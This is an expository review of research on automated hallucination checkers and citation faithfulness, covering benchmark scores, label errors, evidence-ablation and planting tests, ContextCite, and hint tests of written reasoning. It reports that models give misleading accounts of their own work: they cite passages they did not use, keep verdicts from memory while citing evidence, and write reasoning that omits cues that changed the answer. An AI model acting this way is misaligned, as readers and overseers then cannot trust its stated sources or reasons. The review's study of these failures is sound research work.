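In 2026 several companies released what they call decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer to a question instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that such models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026. Its system, also called GauntletScore, asks two decision models questions about each part of a claim. It also asks a general language model unless both are confident that the source supports the claim. It counts a contradiction only if two of the three models agree on it.

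### How often the verdict is wrong

LLM-AggreFact combines eleven datasets of claims paired with source documents, and expert annotators labelled whether the documents support each claim. The test set has 29,320 claims. The leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) / 2,

averaged over the datasets. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%.

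The best system on the leaderboard as of 15 November 2026, nimble-v4-max, averages 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, with a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53, so the two are about equal. They sell GauntletScore and keep its workings secret, but they released its verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score. Progress has been slow, since the leading small model that Godbole and Jia examined in January 2025 already averaged 77.4%.

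Different kinds of error can produce the same average of 80%. Hobbs and Hinson used a sample of 2,992 claims to compare GauntletScore with each of its three component models alone.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
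| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The decision models miss about a third of the unsupported claims. The general model misses fewer but rejects one supported claim in five. The general model reads each claim only once, with one instruction, yet its overall score is statistically indistinguishable from GauntletScore's. GauntletScore's more elaborate system mainly changes the balance between the two errors, and it keeps a record that a reviewer can inspect.

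A checker with a good score can still produce mostly false alarms if unsupported claims are rare. RAGTruth, the largest of the eleven datasets, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore rejected 90.8% of the unsupported claims, or about 1,150, but also 15.1% of the supported ones, or about 2,280. If the labels are right, about two thirds of its rejections were wrong. Someone who had to investigate every rejection might well start ignoring them.

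Scores also vary widely with the material. The leading systems reach about 90% on REVEAL and LFQA but only 59.0–60.6% on ExpertQA, not much better than guessing. *InFi-Check* (2026) also reports a gap for GPT-4o, which scored 90.0% on the paper's own test set and 76.7% on an older one, FRANK. A single published score is therefore weak evidence of how well a checker will do on someone's own documents.

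*FaithBench* (2024) concentrates on difficult cases. Annotators marked errors in summaries by ten language models, and could label a passage "questionable" or "benign" where calling it a hallucination seemed too simple. Existing detectors were only around 50% accurate, but *FaithBench* had selected articles whose summaries divided the detectors, so low scores were to be expected. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* later tested FaithJudge, a way of prompting a language-model judge, on FaithBench. It reported balanced accuracy of 84.0% with o3-mini-high as the judge and 79.5% with GPT-4o.

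For FACTS Grounding, which scores long answers based on a supplied document, Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judge models on 320 private examples and ranked them by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct with the share of that label's examples it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.3% and GPT-5 scored 65.2%. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because about four fifths of the examples had the same label. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (76.9% against 75.9%), but its F1 on the rarer label was 15.9%, against 46.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

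People make mistakes at this task too. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators had two rounds of training in labelling sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Individual annotators were then about 77% accurate, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed. LLM-AggreFact uses different texts and a different measure, so these figures don't show that programs are now more accurate than people, but they do suggest that one hurried person isn't a reliable backup for an automated checker.

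### Error rates of writers and of checkers

A model's hallucination rate measures how often its outputs contain hallucinations, while a checker's error rate measures how often the checker misjudges those outputs. The two are easy to confuse because the same benchmark may contain both. The hallucination rates in RAGTruth's question-answering portion, for example, don't measure how well any program detects hallucinations. Human annotators found at least one hallucination in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

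If a checker does the counting, its mistakes become part of the generator's measured rate. For a true rate p of unsupported claims, a checker will report on average

measured rate = p × (share of unsupported claims rejected) + (1 − p) × (share of supported claims rejected).

Over the full benchmark, GauntletScore rejects 77.2% of unsupported claims and 18.1% of supported ones. At those rates, it would reject about 21% of claims from a generator whose true rate of unsupported claims is 5%, and about 24% from one whose true rate is 10%. The first generator's measured rate would be about four times its true rate, and the gap between the two generators would shrink from 5 percentage points to about 3.

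Solving the equation for p corrects the estimate, but this requires the checker's error rates on similar texts, which have to come from human labels. Godbole and Jia recommend this kind of validation because the direction of the error is hard to predict. On one set of summaries of media interviews, two checkers with the same balanced accuracy gave wrong estimates of how much the generators could improve. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was 12.3% too low, and the estimate from a version of MiniCheck was 11.2% too high. When Godbole and Jia counted whole responses instead of single claims, the errors grew to 18.3% and 21.2%.

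Checkers can also mislead someone who is choosing between generators. On datasets with at least six generators, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged an average of 26% of generator pairs, usually because it found a difference where the human labels showed none, or missed a difference that they did show. It never ranked the significantly worse of two models significantly higher.

These problems affect how to read rankings such as Vectara's, which relies on its own detector. Hobbs and Hinson cite its table of 22 October 2026, where the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Newer models may really add more to their summaries, but part of the difference could also come from the detector handling their writing less well. The table alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

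### Where the errors come from

Checkers often treat shared wording as support. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's pairs of adjacent words also occurred in the document. Among summaries and long answers that copied heavily, the checkers caught unsupported claims only about half the time. The summary that reverses the two days in the memo contains an error of this kind, because nearly all its words are in the source. The checkers also often rejected supported claims that used different words, so a model that paraphrases well may score worse than one that copies.

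A checker that can process only short texts has to split the document into chunks, test the claim against each one, and accept it if any chunk supports it. It can therefore reject a sound claim when the evidence is spread over several chunks. Suppose the claim is that the budget meeting is in Room 4. Page 2 lists the meeting in the same room as the staff lunch, and page 9 lists the lunch in Room 4. If the pages are in different chunks, the checker rejects the claim because neither page supports it alone.

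To measure this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and on chunks of about 500 tokens. With chunks, it accepted claims 6% less often on average. In 8 of 11 datasets, when chunking had separated words that matched the claim, over 10% of its verdicts changed from supported to unsupported. Newer models can read much longer texts at once, so they don't need chunks, but they may still fail to connect the two pages. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found that a small trained checker did much worse than larger models on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Adding artificial examples of such reasoning to its training improved its performance.

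Claims can lose their meaning when a checker takes them out of context. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", where nobody can tell what "this" refers to. They had a language model look at each claim in their collection without its document, and discarded about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or impossible to verify. A program can rewrite claims so that they stand alone ("A population of 500 deer is not considered overpopulation"), but it may get the reference wrong, and the checker would then judge a claim that isn't in the original text.

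Whether splitting helps depends on the text. Godbole and Jia cite earlier work in which it hardly improved the checkers' performance. One of LLM-AggreFact's datasets, AggreFact-CNN, treats a whole multi-sentence news summary as a single claim. On this dataset, GauntletScore scored 76.5%, while the six systems with the highest averages scored 63.9–67.8%. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for decision model A. It caught several of the additional ones because it read one sentence at a time, and these were typically summaries that were correct except for one detail.

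The same system accepted 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, while model A accepted 88%. In many of its mistakes, it rejected a fair paraphrase or insisted on a trivial missing detail. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents sort these errors, and no person checked the result. The sample of 57 summaries is also small.

The task is generally harder with long inputs. Decision model A scored 80.2% on documents of under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. The mix of datasets differs between the two groups, so length may not explain the whole difference. An 800-word document is still short compared with a contract or a medical record.

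LLM-AggreFact's texts are in English, so its scores don't measure how a checker performs in other languages. Checkers that rely on shared words are likely to do especially badly when the input and the finished text are in different languages. An English summary of a French report, for example, may share little with it except names and numbers.

### Disputed labels

Some apparent mistakes by checkers are mistakes in the labels. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth examples that raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. A stricter standard could explain part of this increase. But if the original annotators missed even half of the added cases, many of GauntletScore's apparent false alarms on RAGTruth were probably correct.

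Seo and colleagues looked for faulty labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged every example. Two of the researchers examined a case if any model disagreed with the human label and three further judges approved that model's reasoning. Of these 344 cases, 117 were mislabelled (6.7% of all the examples) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). In the remaining 68, the model was wrong.

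The two researchers initially agreed on just 52.4% of these difficult cases. One of the ambiguous examples depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" in a football article meant the same team. A reader who knows Manchester United's nickname would accept the claim, but another reader might not. The document doesn't supply the connection, and definitions of hallucination differ on whether a checker may use this much background knowledge to infer it.

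Cleaning the labels moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine models and o1 from third to second. The cleaning probably favours language models somewhat, because the researchers examined a label only if at least one of four models had given a different one. Mistakes that the annotators and all four models shared stayed in the data. The researchers excluded those four models from the ranking to limit this bias.

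Atasoy and colleagues reviewed labels in two older sets of summaries. Where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the label, two adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time in one set and 87% in the other. The adjudicators agreed with each other 88% and 83% of the time, respectively. They were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. If they could not settle a case, the models' verdicts also counted as votes. The results are good evidence that the old labels contain errors, but weaker evidence of how many.

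### Mechanical checks on numbers and names

When the input is a table or a program's output, a checker can verify some things without interpreting language. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested this on credit card advice. An optimisation program calculates the best set of cards for a household, and a language model explains the result. The model must also list its claims in a fixed format and declare the evidence, names and numbers that each claim uses. The checker then applies four rules, which Gupta calls gates, to these declarations.

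- The evidence must exist in the program's output.
- Each name must be on a list of permitted names.
- Each number must match a permitted number exactly.
- The evidence must be of the right type, so a claim that a card's fee is worth paying has to cite a calculation about that fee.

In one of Gupta's illustrations, a model generates the claim that the card "citi-strata-elite" beats "amex-gold" by $691.60 on dining. The evidence exists, its type is right and $691.60 is a permitted number, but the claim fails because "amex-gold" isn't among the permitted names. The system can return the claim to the model with the reason it failed, for another attempt.

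Before any such repair, the rules rejected 80.3% of the claims by GPT-4o-mini and 47.9% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gupta stresses that these aren't hallucination rates. A claim can cite the wrong type of evidence and still be true, and every claim by Claude that still failed after one repair attempt had cited the wrong type of evidence. Only one of them also had a faulty number. The number rule also rejects "2400.0" if the permitted form is "2400.00". Partly because of such differences in format, the majority verdict of three human raters agreed with the program's on only half of a sample of 25 claims.

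The rules can also miss errors. They apply only to what the model declares, so a false statement in the explanation passes if the model leaves it out of the list. The rules also don't tie a number to a particular card, so they could miss the same kind of error as the reversed days in the memo. If the program gives $300 for one card and $500 for another, an explanation that swaps the amounts could pass because it contains only permitted names and numbers.

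Such checks are still worth having where an invented figure would be harmful. They take millionths of a second and return the same result every time. By contrast, when Gupta had GPT-4o choose the more useful of two explanations, it picked whichever came first in 83% of calls. The checks could be improved by treating equivalent numbers as equal, storing each number with the item it describes, and having a separate checker read the prose.

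### Checkers that ignore their evidence

A language model used as a checker can fail to use the source in its input, just as any other model can. Given the document that places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, a checker that relied on memory would reject "Cape Town" and accept "Paris", and would be wrong about the document both times. Most supported claims in ordinary tests are also true in the world. For those claims, memory and the source lead to the same verdict, so a high score doesn't show which one the checker used.

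Sometimes a judge's instructions can lead it to accept claims that the input doesn't support. *HalluScan* tells its judge to assess claims against both the supplied context and general knowledge, but calls the resulting score faithfulness. A judge following this instruction could accept "in Room 4" using outside information about where the firm meets.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested whether fact-checking models depend on the evidence they cite. They gave a model a claim and a set of sentences, and asked whether the sentences supported the claim, refuted it, or didn't give enough information. The model also had to name the sentences it used. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this for four rounds. They used only claims that the full text either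 supported or refuted, so a model should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

The main test used claims about Wikipedia articles from the FEVER dataset. The table shows how often each model returned the original correct verdict, calculated from the published scores. Higher is better in the first column and worse in the last.

| Model | All sentences present | After one deletion | After four deletions |
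|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fact-checking training | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with and without evidence | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

A verdict can survive the first deletion without the model being at fault, because the article may state a fact twice or the model may have relied on one sentence and cited another. This probably explains much of the Gemini model's 20.1%, since hardly any of its verdicts survived every deletion. GPT-4o-mini and the unmodified Llama kept far more of theirs, which Deng and colleagues attribute to parametric knowledge. That seems likely, though they acknowledge that some evidence may remain even after several deletions.

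Ordinary training made the problem much worse while raising accuracy. The training examples always included the evidence, so the model never had to learn when to withhold a verdict. That alone can't explain why it was still right 85.6% of the time without the sentences it had cited. Random guessing between the two verdicts would be right only about half the time if supported and refuted claims were about equally common. The model must also have used its memory, clues in the wording of the claims, or leftover evidence. Its initial accuracy of 96.2% was the highest in the table and gave no sign of the problem.

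To address this, the researchers showed the model each training claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, and taught it to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. Because annotators rarely mark every relevant sentence, the researchers had three other models look for more and kept the sentences that most of them chose. The trained model also passed the deletion test on claims about science, climate and COVID-19 that it hadn't been trained on. Its initial accuracy on the climate claims was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for the model trained in the ordinary way. Some of that difference may come from correct verdicts that the ordinarily trained model supplied from memory. All the models in this study are small or superseded, so the results don't show how far current frontier models depend on the evidence they cite.

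Sometimes a model should reach the true verdict even when its evidence is incorrect. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) measures whether models do this. With the paper's method, GPT-4o-mini was right 67.1% of the time with correct evidence and 55.4% with incorrect evidence. Resisting incorrect evidence is useful for checking a rumour, but it causes errors when a program checks whether a summary matches its source.

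## Can an answer be supported by a document that the model did not use?

The fact-checking models that still gave correct verdicts without their evidence had originally cited that evidence as their basis. A similar mismatch can occur in any system that cites its sources, usually by putting a number after each statement to show which document it came from. The model may have learned the answer in training and cited a document that happened to agree. A reader who finds the statement in that document would then normally assume, mistakenly, that the model got it from there.

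### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document was in the model's input.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

By this definition every faithful citation is correct, but a correct citation can be unfaithful.

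Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another only praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. If it took the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If it remembered the answer and then picked a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same text in both cases. A model that post-rationalises carelessly might cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin". A checker that compares the answer with the cited document could catch that mistake, but it would pass a citation of the first document even if the model had not used it.

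A reader who opens the cited document and finds that it supports the answer, for example that Berlin is the capital, has good grounds to believe the answer, wherever the model got it from. But people also use citations to decide how much to check. A reader who has found ten correct citations in a row may trust the eleventh, and if the model was answering from memory all along, the eleventh may concern a fact that changed after its training. Wallat and colleagues are mainly concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that many readers can't easily check them.

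Some systems cannot guarantee faithful citations because they generate the whole answer first and then search separately for documents that match it. The model therefore does not use the cited documents to write the answer. If the model generates its own citations with the documents in its input, the citations may be faithful, but this is not guaranteed.

### The planting test

If a citation reflects where an answer came from, adding irrelevant text to the input shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this in four steps on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them.

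1. The model answered a question from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions, using five short Wikipedia passages. It attached citations to particular words in its answer.
2. The researchers copied one of the cited phrases to the end of a different passage. The phrases were usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its input.
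4. The researchers counted how often it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

A phrase on its own provides very little support for an answer. For example, the words "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage don't establish that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin. Even so, the model cited randomly chosen passages in 12% of cases (116 of 936) once they contained such a phrase. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

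Wallat and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. That wording is too strong, because 57% is how often the model cited a passage containing a planted phrase, under the conditions where it did so most often. It doesn't measure how many citations are unfaithful when the documents haven't been altered. Adding the missing name to a passage on the right subject may also bring the passage closer to supporting the answer, which could explain part of the difference between 12% and 57%.

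### Repeating the test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. For example, when asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

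They also added a control. The original test recorded how often a model cited the altered passage, but not how often it would have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan subtract one from the other:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

In their main test, the second term is zero by design. They plant the words only in a passage that the model didn't cite for that claim. Removing the words restores the original input, and since the model always picks the most probable token, it produces the original answer again.

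The control matters much more when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the answer cited them, so the citation rate before planting was 100%. After planting, it was 79–90% if any citation of the passage counts. Without the control, that would look like very widespread post-rationalisation, although planting lowered the rate. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, planting raised the rate for these passages by 11–20 percentage points.

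The table shows the percentage of claims in the main test whose citation moved to the passage with the planted words. The first column of figures is for the original model. The other three models are search agents that other researchers trained from it.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
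| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The 14.0% for Natural Questions is 52 of 371 claims. Khan and Bhuyan also give a pooled rate of 10.7% for the original model and label it exploratory, but their counts add up to 170 of 1,987 claims, or 8.6%. A pooled rate means little anyway, because the rate is much lower on RAGTruth, whose passages come from the wider web, than on the three datasets based on Wikipedia.

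The search agents were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded them for correct final answers. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on whether a citation named the passage the model had used. This training produced no detectable improvement in the planting test. With these sample sizes, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is possible. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, a rise of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth.

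This comparison has two weaknesses. The agents normally run their own searches over several turns, but here they received five fixed passages and had to cite in an unfamiliar format. The study also had no model that received ordinary training on the same data, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of further training in general.

### Why 57% and 14% are not comparable

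The condition in which Command R+ reached 57% resembles Khan and Bhuyan's main test, where the control is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Adding a control therefore does not explain the fall from 57% to 14%, and the fall does not show progress either.

The two studies used very different models, planted different words, and counted differently. Wallat and colleagues seem to have calculated their rates only from answers in which the original phrase reappeared, which happened in 63–70% of cases. Khan and Bhuyan kept every claim and counted those with no matching sentence in the new answer as unmoved.

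The citation format probably matters as well. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could gain a citation only if the original passage lost it. Command R+ can list several passages after the same phrase, so it could cite the altered passage in addition to the original, which is a smaller error but counts the same.

### What a moved citation does not prove

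When the citation for Heath Ledger moved to the cartoon, the source of the name may not have changed. The model could have read "Heath Ledger" in the passage about him both times and attached the wrong number the second time, or it could equally have remembered the name both times. The moved citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory, but it does show that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, so the citation number is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

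Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model might instead have cited the cartoon passage as a clumsy way of following instructions, since their prompt told it to use only the passages and, after planting, that passage did contain the words of the claim. They didn't check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits. It is not very convincing in the Ledger case, because the four planted words mention neither the film nor the part, and a much better source was available.

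The way models generate citations may explain why the numbers move so easily. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with short questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question once with a one-sentence document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to open a citation bracket after its answer.

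The question was the same in both runs, but the document mentioned Uganda in only one of them. The activations at the word "Uganda" in the question were enough on their own to restore or remove the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss would have expected if the citation depended on how the model had arrived at that word. The researchers suggest that whether the model cites depends partly on a check of whether the document and the question name the same thing, and that this check runs alongside the process that produces the answer. If so, a model could recall "Kampala" from memory and still cite the document because it mentions Uganda. The experiment used one small model and a very simple task, so the same may not hold for long answers.

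### Changing the fact

A more direct way to find where an answer came from is to change the answer in the documents, as Longpre and colleagues did with names and dates in their tests of knowledge conflicts. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used this method to study citations. They looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages it had received. They replaced that number throughout the passages and asked the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it gave the old one.

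They tested six open-weight models on ASQA, a dataset whose questions call for longer answers. The share of classifiable claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so readers could not tell the two apart by checking whether a claim had a citation.

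Small details of the procedure greatly affect these rates. At first the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give a different year in its text, and a model that copied "2016" from the title appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. Moving a year by 120 to 200 years instead of 2 to 5 also raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 4.6% to 16.3%. A model may well reject a date because it is absurd, which isn't the same as ignoring the passage.

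Answers that do change are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims, and it followed the altered passage in 191 of those. A passage can therefore override the model's memory when the two disagree, but we still can't tell which one the model used in its original answer, when they agreed and either would have been enough.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could identify claims that came from memory by checking each claim against the altered passages. The entailment models did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.55. The researchers argue that this failure is inevitable, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary documents, because comparing a remembered claim with a passage that agrees with it can't show that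 the claim came from memory.

However, the experiment doesn't demonstrate this, because the cited passages no longer contained the remembered numbers after they were altered. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory matched the passage it cited. A mechanical check on numbers would have caught all of these, so the result also reflects how poorly the entailment models handled changed figures.

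### Removing passages at random

Changing a fact works only if the answer contains a value that a program can find and replace. Only 16.5% of the answers to ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, contained one. A more general method, input ablation, removes parts of the input and measures how the probability of the answer changes. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited version, divides the input into parts, usually sentences, and estimates how much each one contributed to a response the model has already generated.

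1. Remove a random subset of the sentences, keeping each one with a probability of one half.
2. Give the model what remains and record the probability p that it now assigns to the original response. The model doesn't need to generate anything new.
3. Repeat this with other random subsets, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.
5. Use the weights of the linear model as the sentences' scores.

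The linear model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it wasn't, and w₁ is that sentence's score. The left-hand side is a rescaled probability. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, which suits a linear formula badly, while the rescaled version can take any value. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero or close to it, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 trials can be enough for a text of 98 sentences. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total.

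Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the response fell, and by checking whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of other random removals. On two question-answering datasets and one dataset of news summaries, ContextCite with 32 trials matched or beat removing one sentence at a time, as well as scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention did nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but much worse for Phi-3-mini, so its success with one model is weak evidence that it will work for another. Both tests measure how well a method predicts the effects of removing text, which is what ContextCite is built to predict, and don't directly test whether a statement came from a particular sentence.

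The researchers estimate that tracing a response with 32 trials takes 32 times as much computation as generating it. However, the trials can run at the same time, and one set covers every statement in the response. A user can also run the method only on answers that seem doubtful.

Influence scores can help with verification. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences for each of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones substantially better than when it had the whole input. This method combines a measure of influence with a check of support. If a summary reverses the two days in the budget memo, the memo's sentence should still get a high score, and a checker can then see that it doesn't support the summary.

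Another use is pruning, in which the model answers the question again with only the highest-scoring sentences as its input. This improved the answers on both datasets tested. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that pruning helps when the model found the right sentences the first time but misread them because of distracting text around them. Pruning can't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences. For both uses, the researchers ran 256 trials per answer instead of 32.

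ContextCite can also miss a real dependence on the input. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", and only the year of birth is in the source. The age follows from the model's own first sentence, which stays in place during every trial. Removing the source may therefore have no effect on the age, and ContextCite may find no source for it.

### When two passages state the same fact

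A more general problem arises when documents repeat the same information. For example, a folder might contain both the memo that moves the budget meeting to Thursday and a calendar that gives the same day, and a model might answer "Thursday". The probability it assigns to that answer depends on which texts are present.

| Texts in the input | Probability of "Thursday" |
|---|---|
| Memo and calendar | 0.95 |
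| Memo only | 0.95 |
| Calendar only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing only the memo or only the calendar does not change the probability, so a method that removes one text at a time gives both a score of zero, even though removing both lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.20.

ContextCite does better because some of its random subsets leave out both texts. If the four cases are equally common and we ignore LASSO's preference for small weights, each text gets a weight of 2.17, half the 4.33 that the memo would have received as the only source. The linear model also becomes less accurate, predicting a probability of 0.42 with neither text present when the true value is 0.20.

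More copies make this worse. With five copies, any one of them makes a difference only when the other four are absent, which happens in one trial out of 16. Each copy gets a weight of 0.27, which LASSO may reduce to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated this kind of failure and suggest holding out a few trials to test whether the linear model predicts them.

Real documents repeat facts often enough for this to matter. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of the questions in the main sample, a required fact was also established by a passage or chart other than the source marked in the test set. In one report, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections appeared on pages 7 and 34, each time in both a chart and a sentence. A language model did the original annotation, and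 a human review of 60 questions suggests that the true rate is closer to a third.

The researchers then covered up parts of the documents and asked four models the questions again, using only questions that had such copies and that the model had answered correctly from the full text. When they covered only the marked source, 76–94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20–53% when they covered every copy they had found. For 41–56% of the answers, covering the marked source alone would have suggested that the answer didn't depend on it, but the model got the answer wrong once every copy was covered. The test included only 25 to 32 answers per model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the effect was large in all four, including GPT-6.1 Sol.

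Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When a fact had copies, the marked passage received about a third of the score it would have received without them, and all the copies together received about as much as a single source normally does. This is close to what the memo and calendar example predicts.

A system that tests its own citations by hiding the cited passage, and withholds the answer if it stays the same, would withhold many good answers just because the document states the fact twice. Hiding all the copies together avoids this. Yuan and colleagues used a model to find the copies, and hiding those had 78% of the additional effect of hiding the copies they had marked by hand. If the answer changes when every copy is hidden, it depended on the fact being somewhere in the input, but no combination of removals can show which copy the model read.

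The model's memory acts like another copy of the information, one that nobody can delete from the input. Deleting both the memo and the calendar may therefore not change the answer, even if the model took the day from one of them. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low ContextCite scores identify which of their claims from Qwen2.5-7B came from memory. The AUROC was 0.507, no better than guessing. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79 over the six models. But that comparison mainly detects whether the model had memorized the number, and a model can still take a number from the passages when it has memorized it.

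### The model's own account

Wallat and colleagues regard a citation as the model's own account of what it used, since the model generates it to explain its statement. A model's written reasoning is a longer account of the same kind. Researchers can avoid relying on such accounts by deriving citations from the model's internals, as the method MIRAGE does.

A common way to test such an account is to add a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again, adding that a colleague thinks the answer is C, and this time the model answers C. If its written reasoning gives other reasons for C and never mentions the colleague, it has left out something that changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 and found that a model's written reasoning can omit a cue that influenced its answer. Wallat and colleagues modelled their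 planting test on that work.

Hints have an advantage over planted phrases because the change from B to C is itself evidence that the hint had an effect, so the researcher knows one thing that a complete account should include. The test still needs a control, because a model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes switch from B to C without any hint. In those cases there is no effect of the hint to report, and counting them as omissions would overstate how often the model's reasoning omits a hint that mattered. Researchers can estimate how often the answer changes by chance by repeating the test without the hint, as Khan and Bhuyan did for planted phrases.

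It also matters which text the researcher reads, since some of the models that Luo and colleagues tested often mentioned a conflict only in their reasoning. Khan and Bhuyan cite work on two of their search agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, in which the written reasoning didn't always match the agents' searches or answers. According to research that Wallat and colleagues cite, models rely heavily on written reasoning in some tasks, but in others they would have given the same answer without it.

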